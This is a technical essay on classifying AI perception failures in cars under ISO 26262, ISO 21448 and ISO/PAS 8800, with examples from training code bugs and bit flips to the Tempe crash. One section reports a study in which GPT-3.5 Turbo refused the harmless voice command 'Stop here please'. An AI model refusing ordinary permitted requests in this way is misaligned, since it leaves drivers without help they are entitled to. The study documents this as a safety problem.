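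The argument about violated requirements is the stronger of the two, but it works only where no requirement exists. If the dataset specification calls for 5,000 images of wheelchair users at night, but a copying script skips a folder and only 50 reach the training set, the team has violated a requirement through a mistake that an engineer can find. The resulting network may be identical to one from a team whose specification never mentioned wheelchairs.

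Whether a cause is classed as a fault or a functional insufficiency depends partly on how much the team wrote down. A team with vague data requirements will record few faults and many insufficiencies, and a manager who counts only faults will think the team's work is better.

### What "classic systematic faults" separates

ISO/PAS 8800 treats the gap in the data as an insufficiency. According to Hawkins, developers have to fulfil the ISO 26262 series to argue that there is no unreasonable risk from "random hardware faults and classic systematic faults". ISO's introduction also separates the risk from these faults from the risk from functional insufficiencies. Under a separate rule, refined AI safety requirements can come from influencing factors or root causes of functional insufficiencies, among other sources.

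The word "classic" probably serves to exclude flaws that meet the definition of a systematic failure but arise from learning. It would be unnecessary if a gap in the data could not also count as a systematic fault. This is an inference from the wording, and a team should check it against clause 3.4. A summary from UL Solutions similarly lists "classical systematic and random faults" next to functional insufficiencies.

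ISO's published scope dropped the word and refers only to "systematic errors", so someone who reads the scope alone could classify the missing wheelchair users as a systematic error. The requirement that Hawkins reports is the better guide because it determines which standard a team must follow.

Hawkins's road sign example deals only with functional insufficiencies and assumes another team handles random hardware failures and systematic faults "in the execution platform", meaning the software and hardware that run the network. Burton makes almost the same distinction. Methods for safe software, such as those that prevent divisions by zero or mismatched pointers, suit the platforms on which a network trains and runs but are poorly suited to finding errors caused by missing training data.

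### Defects in training and inference code

An AI system has two bodies of code. The inference code runs in the car, where it prepares the image and computes the network's output. The training code runs only in a data centre, but its mistakes reach the car through the network's parameters.

Suppose a requirement calls for training on every pedestrian at least 16 pixels tall. A programmer applies the limit after the code has shrunk the image to a third of its width and height, so training ignores everyone shorter than 48 pixels in the original. The code runs without an error message, and the network learns to detect nearby people well but misses distant ones, just as a network with a gap in its data would. Inspecting the car's software doesn't reveal the cause, a classic systematic fault that can be found only by comparing the training code with its requirement.

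Such mistakes are common. For *Taxonomy of Real Faults in Deep Learning Systems* (2020), Humbatova, Jahangirova and colleagues analysed 1,059 items, such as code changes, bug reports and questions from programmers, and interviewed 20 researchers and practitioners. They sorted the problems into five groups: the model, tensors and inputs (the arrays of numbers that pass through a network), training, graphics processor use, and calls to software libraries. Of 21 other developers surveyed, at least half had experienced 13 of the 15 categories they were asked about.

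That taxonomy does not separate code defects from causes of insufficiencies the way ISO/PAS 8800 does. An array of the wrong shape or a wrong library call is clearly a code defect. The training group also includes unbalanced or scarce training data, and the model group includes unsuitable layers. ISO/PAS 8800 would treat these as causes of insufficiencies, so a team that uses the taxonomy as a checklist for ISO 26262 has to remove them or handle them separately. The survey also measured how many developers had encountered a problem, not how often it leads to a dangerous output.

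Possenti, Cianca and colleagues (2026) have a similar difficulty with the word "fault" in their taxonomy of camera, lidar and radar problems, *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles*. They use the term broadly, including for fog, but separate the causes. Hardware, calibration and software faults match the strict ISO 26262 definition, while weather and other external interference correspond to the performance limitations and triggering conditions of ISO 21448. Their software can insert 94 kinds of disturbance into recordings, 41 of them for cameras, at four levels of severity.

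These disturbances reproduce symptoms, and causes covered by different standards can produce the same symptom. A blurred image may come from a damaged lens or from fog. The network receives similar pixels in both cases and may miss the same person, so the team cannot classify the cause from the image or the output and has to find out what blurred the image.

Engineers also disagree about how to classify calibration drift. Possenti and colleagues place a sensor that has drifted out of alignment under ISO 26262, while Abbaspour and colleagues use calibration drift as an example of a functional insufficiency. Placing it under ISO 26262 is easier to defend when the drift takes the sensor outside its specified tolerance, because the sensor then no longer meets its requirements.

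### Faulty tools

A software tool can introduce a fault that no one on the team made. Part 8 of ISO 26262 therefore requires the team to judge whether a malfunction in each tool could introduce an error into the product or hide one, and how likely the team is to notice. These two judgements give the tool a confidence level from 1 to 3. At levels 2 and 3, the team has to qualify the tool, for example by validating it, and the methods depend on the ASIL.

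ISO/PAS 8800 has its own clause on this subject, clause 15, with separate headings for AI development frameworks and for other tools. The reason for a separate treatment is easy to see with two tools from the braking camera project:

- A converter translates the finished network for the car's processor. The team can run 10,000 images through the original and the converted network and compare the scores. If a bug in the converter damages one layer, many scores will differ, so the team is likely to notice.
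- A training framework computes the small steps by which the parameters change. If a bug makes some of these steps slightly wrong, the result is a different network that still works fairly well. No correct network exists for comparison, and an engineer will probably blame the data for the extra misses.

The training framework therefore warrants less trust, even though it never runs in a car. A team can test the framework's individual operations on small problems with known answers, or train the same network in two frameworks and compare the results. The comparison gives only weak evidence because two training runs differ even without a bug.

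Hawkins reports that developers deploying an AI system in a car must also identify the differences between the development environment and the one in which the system will run, and evaluate how they could affect safety. Some differences, such as quantization, are deliberate and do not fit neatly into one class.

### Bit flips in a network's parameters

Some memory failures are random hardware faults unrelated to training. Radiation or an electrical disturbance can flip a single bit, and a damaged cell can stay at one value permanently.

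The effect depends on which bit changes. A common format stores each parameter in 32 bits: one for the sign, eight for the exponent, which sets the order of magnitude, and 23 for the digits. If a parameter is 0.01, flipping the last digit bit changes it by about one billionth. Flipping the highest exponent bit changes it to 3.4 × 10³⁶, which can swamp every other number in the calculation.

*Terminal Brain Damage* (Hong, Frigo et al., 2019) measured how single bit flips in parameters affect the accuracy of 19 image classifiers built on six network designs. Most of the classifiers had at least one parameter in which one flipped bit removed more than 90% of the accuracy. The paper estimated that 40 to 50% of a network's parameters could each cause an accuracy loss of more than 10% if the wrong bit flipped.

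These figures describe the worst bit in each parameter, because the study concerned attackers who choose their target. Random flips are much less harmful on average. If 45% of the parameters have one dangerous bit out of 32, a random flip has a 0.45 / 32, or about 1.4%, chance of hitting one. About 70 flips would then cause one serious loss of accuracy on average. A parameter may have more than one dangerous bit, which would raise the probability, and a driving function may react differently from an image classifier.

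The effect of a bit flip also depends on how long it lasts. A flip in an intermediate result spoils one image, and in the wet-road calculation the car could tolerate 19 missed images in a row. A flip in a stored parameter affects every image until the software writes the correct value back. A team could compute a checksum of all parameters every half second. At 30 images per second, this would detect the flip within 15 images and leave four images' time to reload a clean copy. Memory with error-correcting codes repairs a single flip immediately.

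None of these measures helps the wheelchair user. The checksum confirms that the parameters in the car match those produced by training, but it does not detect what the trained model fails to recognize.

### Annex C and the gap analysis

The two informative annexes on ISO 26262 concern this border between conventional software and learned behaviour. Annex C, "ISO 26262 gap analysis for ML", is about seven pages long in the published edition. In ISO's August 2024 draft, it has one section on part 4 of ISO 26262, which covers system development, and one on part 6, which covers software. The software section takes up about six pages, so most of the gaps that ISO analyses are in part 6.

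*An Analysis of ISO 26262* (Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki, 2017) found that the standard assumes developers specify a component completely and then check each refinement against the specification. A training set breaks this assumption because it is always incomplete. The paper came out before the first edition of ISO 21448 appeared in 2019. Engineers then had no vehicle standard for functional insufficiencies, so the natural solution was to adapt ISO 26262.

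*Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) adapts ISO 26262 to machine learning requirement by requirement. For software unit tests, ISO 26262 calls for structural coverage, a measure of how much of the code the tests have executed. If no test reaches a branch, a mistake there stays hidden. If coverage is too low, developers must add tests or justify the shortfall. The adapted version keeps this requirement and adds another, that the dataset must cover the input domain.

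The paper applies the usual branch coverage directly to decision trees, since a tree consists of branches. For neural networks, it refers to neuron coverage, which counts the neurons that at least one test activates. The comparison with code is weak because a single image passes through nearly all of a network's calculations, so one test would execute almost every instruction. *DeepKnowledge* (2024) calls it inaccurate to equate neurons with software statements and layers with execution paths.

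Coverage also fails to expose a gap in the data. A test set without wild boar could still activate every neuron in the detector through images of cars, trees and pedestrians. The team would then report 100% coverage for a network that has never processed an image of a boar. This supports the view that the gap is not a classic systematic fault, since one of the main methods for finding such faults misses it.

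### Annex F and the software unit

Annex F of ISO/PAS 8800 covers how to identify software units in systems based on neural networks. In ISO 26262, a software unit is the smallest component of the software architecture that developers can test on its own. For the temperature controller, it could be the function that converts volts to degrees. In a neural network, at least two things could be the software unit, and the team's choice affects which errors count as faults.

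The unit could be a routine that performs one kind of calculation, such as a convolution, which multiplies patches of an image by a filter and adds the results. The routine has an exact specification, so a tester can work out the right answer by hand. If the routine returns 11 when the right answer is 12, the code has a defect and ISO 26262 applies. If every routine calculates correctly and the system still misses a pedestrian, that is not a unit failure.

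The other candidate for the software unit is the whole trained network. Its specification is then "find pedestrians within 40 metres", or a better version of it. Missing a pedestrian in a test image is a failed unit test, which in ordinary software normally indicates a fault. Every performance insufficiency would then also appear in the ISO 26262 records, unless the word "classic" were read as excluding it.

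The first choice fits the division of work that ISO's introduction describes, but Annex F may recommend an intermediate unit, such as a group of layers with its own purpose. A team that adopts a unit definition should therefore state in its test plan which standard governs a failed test.

Some ISO 26262 methods also help to find functional insufficiencies, although these are not the standard's subject. Hawkins reports that test cases for AI components must draw on an appropriate combination of methods from part 6 of ISO 26262, which include analysing the requirements, dividing inputs into equivalence classes, testing boundary values and guessing likely errors from experience. For example, if a component must detect pedestrians up to 40 metres away, boundary value analysis leads to tests at 39 and 40 metres.

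### A "quality management" component that could cause harm

The hands-off driving example from Abbaspour and colleagues at Qualcomm shows what can happen when a team relies on the ISO 26262 rating alone. A perception module wrongly reports that the car is inside its ODD. The car is on a motorway-like road beside a real motorway, and the system locates it on the motorway. The system offers hands-off driving, the driver accepts, and a wrongly computed path takes the car out of its lane.

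The "quality management" (QM) rating in the example comes from severe injuries (S2), a low probability of being in the situation (E2) and normal controllability (C2). It is sensitive to its inputs:

| Change to the ratings | Result |
|---|---|
| S2, E2, C2, as in the study | QM |
| Exposure E3 (medium probability) | ASIL A |
| Exposure E4 (high probability) | ASIL B |
| Controllability C3 (difficult to control) | ASIL A |

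A commuter who takes the parallel road every day would have a much higher exposure than E2. The study itself warns that drivers may not know the conditions for using the feature safely, which supports a C3 rating. One can therefore read the example as a wrong ISO 26262 rating, not only as proof that a correct QM rating can hide a hazard.

ISO 21448 requires a closer look at any hazard whose severity and controllability ratings are both above zero, whatever its exposure rating. For a hazard rated S1 and C1, the ISO 26262 table gives QM at every exposure level, so correcting the exposure rating would not give it an ASIL.

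The derived requirements show work that the team would have skipped under a QM rating. The module may make at most one false classification in ten hours of continuous operation, and the example target for the vehicle is at most one undesired event per million kilometres. At 100 km/h, the vehicle covers 1,000 kilometres in ten hours, so if every false classification led to an undesired event, the rate could be 1,000 times the target. The driver and the rest of the system would have to keep all but one in 1,000 false classifications from causing an undesired event, and the team needs evidence that they do.

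The requirements also appear to conflict. The module must classify the road correctly at least 99% of the time and compute a confidence score at least five times per second. At the minimum rate, it produces 180,000 scores in ten hours. If each score counts as a classification, the 99% requirement permits 1,800 errors in that time, while the other error limit permits one. The team would have to define what counts as a single false classification before testing either figure.

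### What each class requires of the developers

ISO 26262 prescribes methods for systematic faults and sets no failure rate for them. *Towards Robust Training Datasets for Machine Learning with Ontologies* (2024) reproduces its table on software error handling. Independent parallel redundancy has no recommendation at ASIL B, is recommended at C, and is highly recommended at D. Graceful degradation, in which a system keeps working with reduced functions, is recommended at B and highly recommended at C and D.

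For random hardware faults, the standard sets numbers. At ASIL D, the target for dangerous failures is below 10⁻⁸ per hour. ISO 21448 also works with quantities, but an engineer cannot look up the rate at which a network misses people in a catalogue of component failure rates. The team has to define an acceptance criterion and measure against it. The differences are as follows:

| Class | Example | Main evidence |
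|---|---|---|
| Classic systematic fault | Training code ignores small pedestrians by mistake | Methods suited to the ASIL, and proof that the mistake is gone |
| Random hardware fault | A bit flips in a stored parameter | Failure rates, and the share of failures that safety mechanisms catch |
| Functional insufficiency | Too few wheelchair users at night in the data | Measured error rates for each group of conditions, compared with an acceptance criterion |

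Misclassifying a problem therefore changes the evidence a team has to produce. If the team treats the lack of wheelchair users in the training data as a systematic fault, it reviews the data process, adds the images, records the correction and closes the case. It has then completed every prescribed method, but the detector may still miss 8% of wheelchair users at night, because nobody had to state a permitted miss rate.

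The opposite mistake is to treat a code defect as an insufficiency. Suppose the inference code keeps at most 64 objects per image and drops the rest, although the specification calls for 100. If one image in 10,000 contains more than 64 objects, the defect barely affects the measured failure rate, and the system meets a criterion of 0.998. But those images come from crowded crossings. A programmer could correct the limit in minutes, and ISO 26262 gives the team a reason to do so even though the system meets the criterion.

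The two kinds of evidence also have different limits. Extra reviews cannot show that a network misses fewer than one pedestrian in a million, and test drives are a poor way to find a defect that appears once a year. A braking camera needs both, for different parts of the same AI system. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* largely avoids dividing the work by technology. It reports that its statistical methods apply to both machine learning and conventional components, though machine learning needs extra care with problems such as overfitting.

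Developers can also move some of the safety requirements out of the network. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* describes a common pattern in which a simple conventional monitor blocks a complex component's output whenever that output leaves a safe range. Developers can then build the monitor to a high integrity level under ISO 26262. If the monitor cannot intervene in every failure mode, the complex component keeps some of the safety requirements.

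A monitor works well for a battery estimator because it can check the charge estimate against voltage and temperature. It helps much less when a network misses a pedestrian, because the monitor would have to detect the person itself, and a simple program cannot do that from the same image. Radar can partly help, as long as its blind spots differ from the camera's.

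## Failures that fit more than one class

Some failures fit two or three classes at once. Under clause 6.7.1 of ISO/PAS 8800, as quoted in *Output Type Before Quality* (2026), an AI error results when "the AI triggering condition activates a fault or a functional insufficiency". This wording makes clear that faults can lead to AI errors, which ISO's free introduction leaves ambiguous. Clause 13.3 requires the safety analysis to identify both faults and functional insufficiencies, so a team that finds an error has to decide which of the two caused it.

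### Wrong labels

If annotators leave a pedestrian without a box, training treats the person as background, like the unlabelled wild boar. The missing box can have at least three causes:

- The labelling instructions tell annotators to skip anyone more than half hidden. The annotators comply, and the specification is insufficient.
- The instructions are right, but annotators in a hurry overlook faint figures. The data are insufficient.
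- A script that merges two label files drops every tenth entry. This is a classic systematic fault.

When people are missing from the labels, relabelling a sample helps to find the cause. If new annotators with the same instructions leave out the same people, the instructions are the likely cause. If they disagree with the old labels on scattered images, the original annotation was careless. If the missing labels follow a regular pattern or all date from one delivery, an engineer should check the script that processed the labels.

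Label errors are common even in widely used datasets. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) estimated that on average at least 3.3% of the test labels were wrong in ten such datasets of images, text and audio. None of the ten was a driving dataset, so the error rate for pedestrian bounding boxes may differ.

Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues (2023) point out in *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* that wrong labels distort evaluation as well as training. If annotators skip 300 of the 10,000 pedestrians in a test set, a detector that misses only those 300 gets a perfect score, while a better detector that finds them gets 300 false alarms. They also note that small amounts of label noise in training may help a model generalize. A wrong label found close to a failure is therefore not always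 its cause.

Labels can also come from sensors or from other networks. If a lidar-based program labels the camera images and misses a person in a wet black coat, the missing label is an AI error in a development tool, and its cause is in a different dataset. The camera model trained on those labels then learns the same error.

### A world that changes after release

If electric scooters come into use after a team has finished its dataset, an engineer could later attribute the resulting errors to an incomplete specification, outdated data or poor generalization, although the team may have made no mistake at the time.

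It is more useful to ask whether the team could have foreseen the change. Snow is predictable, so a dataset without it is a shortcoming in development. Carmakers release new models every year, and a team can plan for that without knowing what they will look like. A new kind of vehicle is harder to plan for, so the shortcoming may be in monitoring. ISO 21448 requires manufacturers to monitor cars in the field, and clause 14 of ISO's August 2024 draft of ISO/PAS 8800 has headings on field data collection, field risk evaluation and retraining. If scooter riders appear in the recordings for two years and nobody acts, the failure belongs to the operating phase, regardless of what the dataset lacked at release.

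Some changes happen inside the car, such as calibration drift. Possenti and colleagues acknowledge that miscalibration caused by ageing may fall under either ISO 26262 or ISO 21448, depending on the safety analysis.

*Temporal Quality Degradation in AI Models* (Vela, Sharp and colleagues, 2022) tested standard models on data from health care, transport, finance and weather, and found that their quality declined over time in 91% of cases. Those models made numerical predictions from records, not from camera images, so the figure is weak evidence of how fast a pedestrian detector ages.

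### Accuracy lost in compression

A network that runs well in a data centre may be too large for a car's processor. To shrink it, developers can store each parameter in 8 bits instead of 32, which allows only 256 possible values for each. If the parameters lie between −1 and 1, these values are about 0.0078 apart, and a parameter of 0.01 becomes 0.0078. Developers can also delete parameters that seem unimportant, or train a smaller network to imitate the large one.

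Compression usually reduces average accuracy only slightly. *Quantizing Deep Convolutional Networks for Efficient Inference* (Krishnamoorthi, 2018) reported that 8-bit versions of many image classifiers stayed within 2% of the original accuracy. But the losses are uneven. *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* (Hooker, Courville and colleagues, 2019) found that compressed and original networks with similar average accuracy behaved very differently on a small subset of images.

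For a braking camera, that subset might be wheelchair users. The network could detect 80% of them before compression and 50% afterwards, while the average detection rate barely changed, as in the earlier training example.

An engineer could record those extra misses as a design insufficiency, because the compressed network can't represent what the original could. If the team had written a requirement that no group may lose more than 5 points, the compressed network would violate it, and the same misses would look like a systematic fault in the conversion. As with the missing wheelchair images, the class depends on what the team wrote down. Another engineer might blame the choice of chip, which the purchasing department made to save money.

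Comparing the two networks on the same images at least shows which step introduced the error. Annex G of ISO's August 2024 draft has a heading for this comparison, "Analysis for differences", next to headings on parameter optimization and on training a small network from a larger one.

### Adversarial patches

An adversarial patch is a printed pattern that an attacker has optimized to make a network give a wrong answer. The attacker needs a copy of the network or a similar one, and adjusts the pattern in small steps until the error becomes likely from many angles and distances. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018) put black and white stickers on a real stop sign. The target classifier gave the wrong answer they had chosen in 84.8% of the video frames filmed from a moving vehicle.

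Even this figure doesn't show whether a car would drive past the sign. If the classifier read the sign correctly in the other 15.2% of frames, a car at 50 km/h would get about 16 correct readings in its 106 useful frames, which is enough to stop it if its system needs only ten.

Abrecht and colleagues treat the patch as a triggering condition and the brittleness of neural networks (their term for poor robustness) as the source of the insufficiency. Willers, Sudholt and colleagues also list patches under brittleness in an earlier paper from the same company, *Safety Concerns and Mitigation Approaches Regarding the Use of Deep Learning* (2020). They consider patches a particular worry for cars because an attacker can alter the street without hacking into any vehicle.

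The rival view is that an adversarial patch is an attack and belongs to cybersecurity, which has its own vehicle standard, ISO/SAE 21434. The strongest reason for this view is that the SOTIF calculation depends on how often each condition occurs. A team can look up how often fog occurs, and fog doesn't become more common because a detector handles it badly, whereas attackers have a reason to print more copies of a patch that works.

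Treating the patch as a trigger lets a team test for it together with graffiti, advertising and dirt, which can have similar effects without an attacker. The remedies can still conflict, because training on patches may lower a network's accuracy on ordinary images, as Abrecht and colleagues warn. A team that classes the patch purely as a security problem may not check for that loss.

### Answers that arrive too late

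If a detector reports a pedestrian's position relative to the car 0.3 seconds late, a car travelling at 50 km/h has moved 4.2 metres since the image was captured. The reported position is correct for that image but wrong for the present, so whether it counts as an AI error depends on whether an engineer compares it with the true position at the time of the image or at the time of the report.

A late prediction can come from an inefficient loop in the code, which is a classic systematic fault if the requirements set a deadline, or from a network too large for the chip, which is a design insufficiency. Compressing the network may fix the delay but reduce accuracy, so the same cheap processor can cause either late predictions or more misses. Abrecht and colleagues count delay among the properties a safety evaluation has to measure, because late predictions can have the same effect as false ones.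 They mention earlier work by Sämann and colleagues that instead lists a lack of efficiency as a separate insufficiency.

Language models make the problem harder because their answers vary in length. Feakins, Habli and colleagues (2026), in *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That*, tested Talk2Drive, an open-source program for driving a car by voice. One model transcribes the driver's speech, a language model chooses a prepared script such as "stop" or "change lane", and the program runs it. The researchers spoke 30 commands to each of four language models:

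| Language model | Average delay | Longest delay | Distance at 50 km/h during the longest delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1.8 s | 4.6 s | 64 m |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.1 s | 4.5 s | 63 m |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3.7 s | 5.2 s | 73 m |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 17.5 s for the language model alone | 105 s | 1.5 km |

The distances are calculated from the delays. The longest ones came from a model that reasons through intermediate steps before it answers. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, transcribing the speech took most of the time, so a faster language model would help little.

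With 30 commands per model, the test shows that such delays occur but not how often, and Feakins and colleagues use it only to show that they occur. They treat delay as a matter for ISO 21448 and conclude that existing solutions for that standard are incomplete for language models in vehicles. Later small, fast models could change the measurements, but the classification would stay uncertain, because when a model usually answers in one second and occasionally in five, the slow answers have no obvious trigger.

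### A refusal to stop

When the researchers said "Stop here please" in the same test, GPT-3.5 Turbo replied that it could not assist, while the other three models chose the stop script. Feakins and colleagues describe the refusal as a failure of value alignment, which ISO/PAS 8800 defines as behaviour "aligned with human values and with the expected human intent of the system".

Developers of general-purpose models train them to decline harmful requests, and in this case that training probably carried over to a harmless one. If so, the cause lies with the company that trained the model. A carmaker that buys access to the model can't inspect the training data, so it can't carry out the dataset analysis that clause 11 describes.

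An engineer could also call the refusal a performance insufficiency, because the model misjudged an ordinary command. Or the engineer could trace the failure to the program around the model, which required the name of a script but received an apology. A conventional check could have detected this and asked the driver again or slowed the car, so its absence may be a gap in the post-processing requirements.

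Another command shows how several components can contribute to one error. When a researcher asked the car to slow down and move to the right lane, the speech recognition returned no text. The language model, Claude Opus 4.5, then selected a change to the left lane. The missing text explains why the model did not receive the command, but not why the system acted without one.

Feakins and colleagues note that ISO/PAS 8800 has only a few short sections on value alignment. They map its suggestions, which include adversarial testing, an ethical framework and a specification of values, to measures that exist for language models. They argue that writing the desired values into the model's instructions is still untested in safety-critical use, and that retraining the model on human feedback is expensive and usually only its developer can do it. They therefore judge the standard's solutions incomplete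 here too. The standard concentrates on other kinds of machine learning, so this is more a gap in its coverage than a mistake in the causal model.

### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car with an automated driving system from Uber struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates serious transport accidents, reconstructed what the system had recorded:

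| Seconds before impact | The system's classification | The path it predicted |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Changes several times between vehicle and unknown object | Changes between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
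| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The sensors detected the pedestrian early and reported no failures. The system never classified her as a pedestrian, which fits the description of a performance insufficiency. Two design decisions kept it from predicting her path. The software discarded her earlier positions each time her classification changed, so it could not determine that she was moving across the road. It also did not assign a crossing goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk.

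The missing goal looks like a typical specification insufficiency, but it might have caused the crash only in combination with the unstable classification and the discarded positions. According to the NTSB, the system could predict a crossing from a person's speed if it continuously classified them as a pedestrian. The discarded positions would have mattered less if the classification had been stable.

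The rule about discarding positions is the hardest to classify. If the design documents called for it, the software followed its specification, and the specification was insufficient. If they required continuous tracking, the rule was a systematic fault. If the rule was ordinary code, it was not part of an AI model, although it turned an unstable classification into a wrong prediction.

At 1.2 seconds before impact, the car was about 22 metres from the woman and travelling at 70 km/h. Stopping in that distance would have required braking at about 8.5 m/s², more than the system's limit of 7 m/s². To avoid braking for false alarms, Uber had programmed the system to wait one second in such emergencies and then brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision. The car hit her at 63 km/h.

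The system was also limited to raising its braking by at most 5 m/s² every second. Even if it had started braking at once, it would still have hit her at about 56 km/h. After the crash, Uber removed the delay and raised that limit to 20 m/s² per second. With both changes, the same calculation gives an impact speed of about 38 km/h. An analysis that recorded only "emergency braking suppressed" would miss the change to the limit, which was the more effective of the two.

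The scenario is also hard to classify as known or unknown under SOTIF, because Uber knew about it but the driving software had no provision for it. Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, its operators had reported people crossing away from crosswalks, and it trained operators to expect them.

In the 2018 crash, the operator of Uber's test car was looking down, and her phone was streaming a television show. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would likely have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. It also faulted Uber for not guarding against such inattention. None of the AI classes covers these failures by the operator and the company, so a database restricted to AI errors would omit an important part of the explanation. Applying ISO/PAS 8800 to this crash is retrospective, because the document did not exist in 2018. It also covers series-production vehicles,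 not test cars.

### Whether the class records the cause or the remedy

Several changes might have prevented the Tempe crash. Uber simulated it with software from September 2018, which classified the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the impact and braked in time. That version combined several changes, so the simulation doesn't show which one was necessary. Volvo simulated its own emergency braking, which Uber had switched off because the two systems' radars could interfere. Assuming ideal sensors, the simulated car avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and slowed to under 16 km/h in the other three.

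An investigator who defines the cause as whatever would have prevented the crash will blame software in one simulation and missing redundancy in the other. An ordinary missed detection at dusk is ambiguous in the same way, because more dusk images, a larger network, a ban on driving at dusk or a radar might each have prevented it. A data team will tend to record it as a data gap, and a network team as a design problem. A company that has just bought better radars may classify most of its missed detections as sensor limitations.

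If an error counts as a specification insufficiency whenever a different specification would have prevented it, then every error counts, because the specification could always have excluded the conditions in which the error occurred. For example, narrowing the operational design domain (ODD) to exclude dusk would prevent all missed detections at dusk. The test therefore has to be limited to specification changes that preserve the function.

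Even then, sharing the blame between causes requires a rule. One candidate is the Shapley value, which credits each remedy with its average contribution over all the orders in which a team could apply the remedies. In the earlier example with invented figures, the camera missed 30% of night pedestrians. More images alone saved 4 percentage points, a larger network alone saved 1, and both together saved 18. The images therefore contributed 4 points if they came first and 17 if they came second:

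images: (4 + 17) / 2 = 10.5 points
network: (1 + 14) / 2 = 7.5 points

By this measure, the data account for 58% of the improvement. If the team also adds a radar that lowers the miss rate to 3% whatever the camera does, the total improvement becomes 27 percentage points. The same calculation over all six possible orders then attributes 20.2 points to the radar, 4.2 to the data and 2.7 to the network. The data's share falls to 15%, although neither the dataset nor the network has changed. The result is reproducible, but it depends on which remedies the team thought to include.

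### Tracing an error to the training data

Some methods try to find the cause in the model directly. Influence functions, which Koh and Liang (2017) adapted to machine learning in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, estimate how the loss on one failed image would change if a particular training image had been absent, without training the model again:

change in loss ≈ (1/N) · ∇L(test)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · ∇L(train)

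The two gradients ∇L show how each image's loss changes with the parameters. H is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss and describes how steeply that loss rises as the parameters move away from their trained values. If the estimate is negative, removing the training image would have lowered the loss on the failed image, so the training image may have a wrong label.

*Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (Basu, Pope and Feizi, 2021) reports that influence estimates are fairly accurate for shallow networks but often wrong for deep ones. A more basic limit is that the method can rank only existing images. It might find the mislabelled pedestrian, but it can't identify a lack of wild boar photographs as the cause of a failure.

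Other methods rank a model's inputs by how much they influenced its output. SHAP, a popular one, does this with Shapley values. *Output Type Before Quality* describes an unnoticed failure of a model that predicts the paths of road users. The cause was a change in brightness, which SHAP ranked eighth, behind features of the path and the scenario. The paper argues that a ranking is the wrong kind of evidence for clause 6.7.1, which describes a directed chain from trigger to error. One example can't show how often SHAP misleads, but the objection holds even for a correct ranking, which would not identify the insufficiency that the brightness activated.

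### Whether two assessors agree

A company can test how far its classes depend on the person who assigns them. It gives the same failures to two assessors who work separately and corrects their agreement for chance, using Cohen's kappa:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of failures on which the two raters agree, and pₑ is the share expected if they assigned classes at random in their usual proportions. Suppose both assign 50% of the failures to data, 30% to design and 20% to specification, and agree on 60% of them. Then pₑ is 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.38, and κ is about 0.35, which means their agreement is only about a third of the way from chance to full agreement.

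Olsen and Shorrock (2010) tested a scheme that the Australian Defence Force used to classify the human factors behind air traffic control incidents. Agreement between assessors was low for both detailed descriptions and broad categories. The result doesn't carry over directly to neural networks, because the scheme classifies human behaviour, but it gives reason for caution, since it shows that experts can use a scheme for years and still classify the same incident differently.

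### How other lists divide the same failures

Willers and colleagues drew up nine "safety concerns" about neural networks in 2020. Three years later, Abrecht and colleagues revised them into fourteen, after feedback from engineers. The two lists treat the borderline cases as follows; the entries for compression and omitted requirements are an interpretation:

| Failure | Willers and colleagues | Abrecht and colleagues |
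|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels | Dependence on labelling quality | Insufficient labelling quality |
| Change after release | Distributional shift over time | Distributional shift over time |
| Loss through compression | No separate concern | Closest: idiosyncrasies of the model building process |
| Adversarial patches | Brittleness | Brittleness |
| Late answers | No separate concern | Part of safety-agnostic performance evaluation |
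| A requirement that omits a case | No separate concern | Misalignment of intention, specification and implementation |

The largest change is to the first item of the 2020 list, that the data poorly approximate the real world. Abrecht and colleagues replaced it with four concerns: the ODD is hard to specify, the data do not cover it, the data contain biases, and the recordings come from a different domain, such as another camera. They also treat a change of camera separately from changes in the world, because developers can control the camera.

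Both lists treat brittleness as a source of insufficiencies, whereas Sämann and colleagues treat a lack of robustness as an insufficiency itself. Willers and colleagues include some characteristics that are not causes and only make safety hard to assess, such as incomprehensible behaviour. A team that converts one list into another must therefore check which step of the causal chain each item describes.

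Possenti and colleagues deal with overlap by adding a class of "synergistic" faults, which combine causes, as when a cracked lens lets moisture condense behind it. An assessor then doesn't have to choose between ISO 26262 and ISO 21448, but the team can't tell from the label alone whether to replace the lens or make the network more tolerant of blurred images.

Abrecht and colleagues defend overlapping classes, arguing that a measure that works where two concerns overlap addresses both. Drift detection, for example, can reveal both a new camera and a new kind of vehicle. They would rather list an extra item than use a broad one that hides a difference between causes.

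The argument is convincing for a team that uses a list to search for problems, because overlap is a smaller risk than a gap. If compression appears under both design and tools, two people may spend time examining it, but if each assumes that the other class covers it, nobody will.

The choice of class matters more when a company counts failures by class or uses the class to decide what evidence it needs. If one assessor files all label errors under data and another files half of them under specification, their yearly totals for each class will differ even if the cars performed identically. The company can avoid much of this by recording the facts behind each classification: the triggering condition, the earliest written requirement violated, if any, and the result of each remedy it tested. For a label error, the record would show whether the annotators followed their instructions and how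 many pedestrians the detector still missed after the team corrected the labels.
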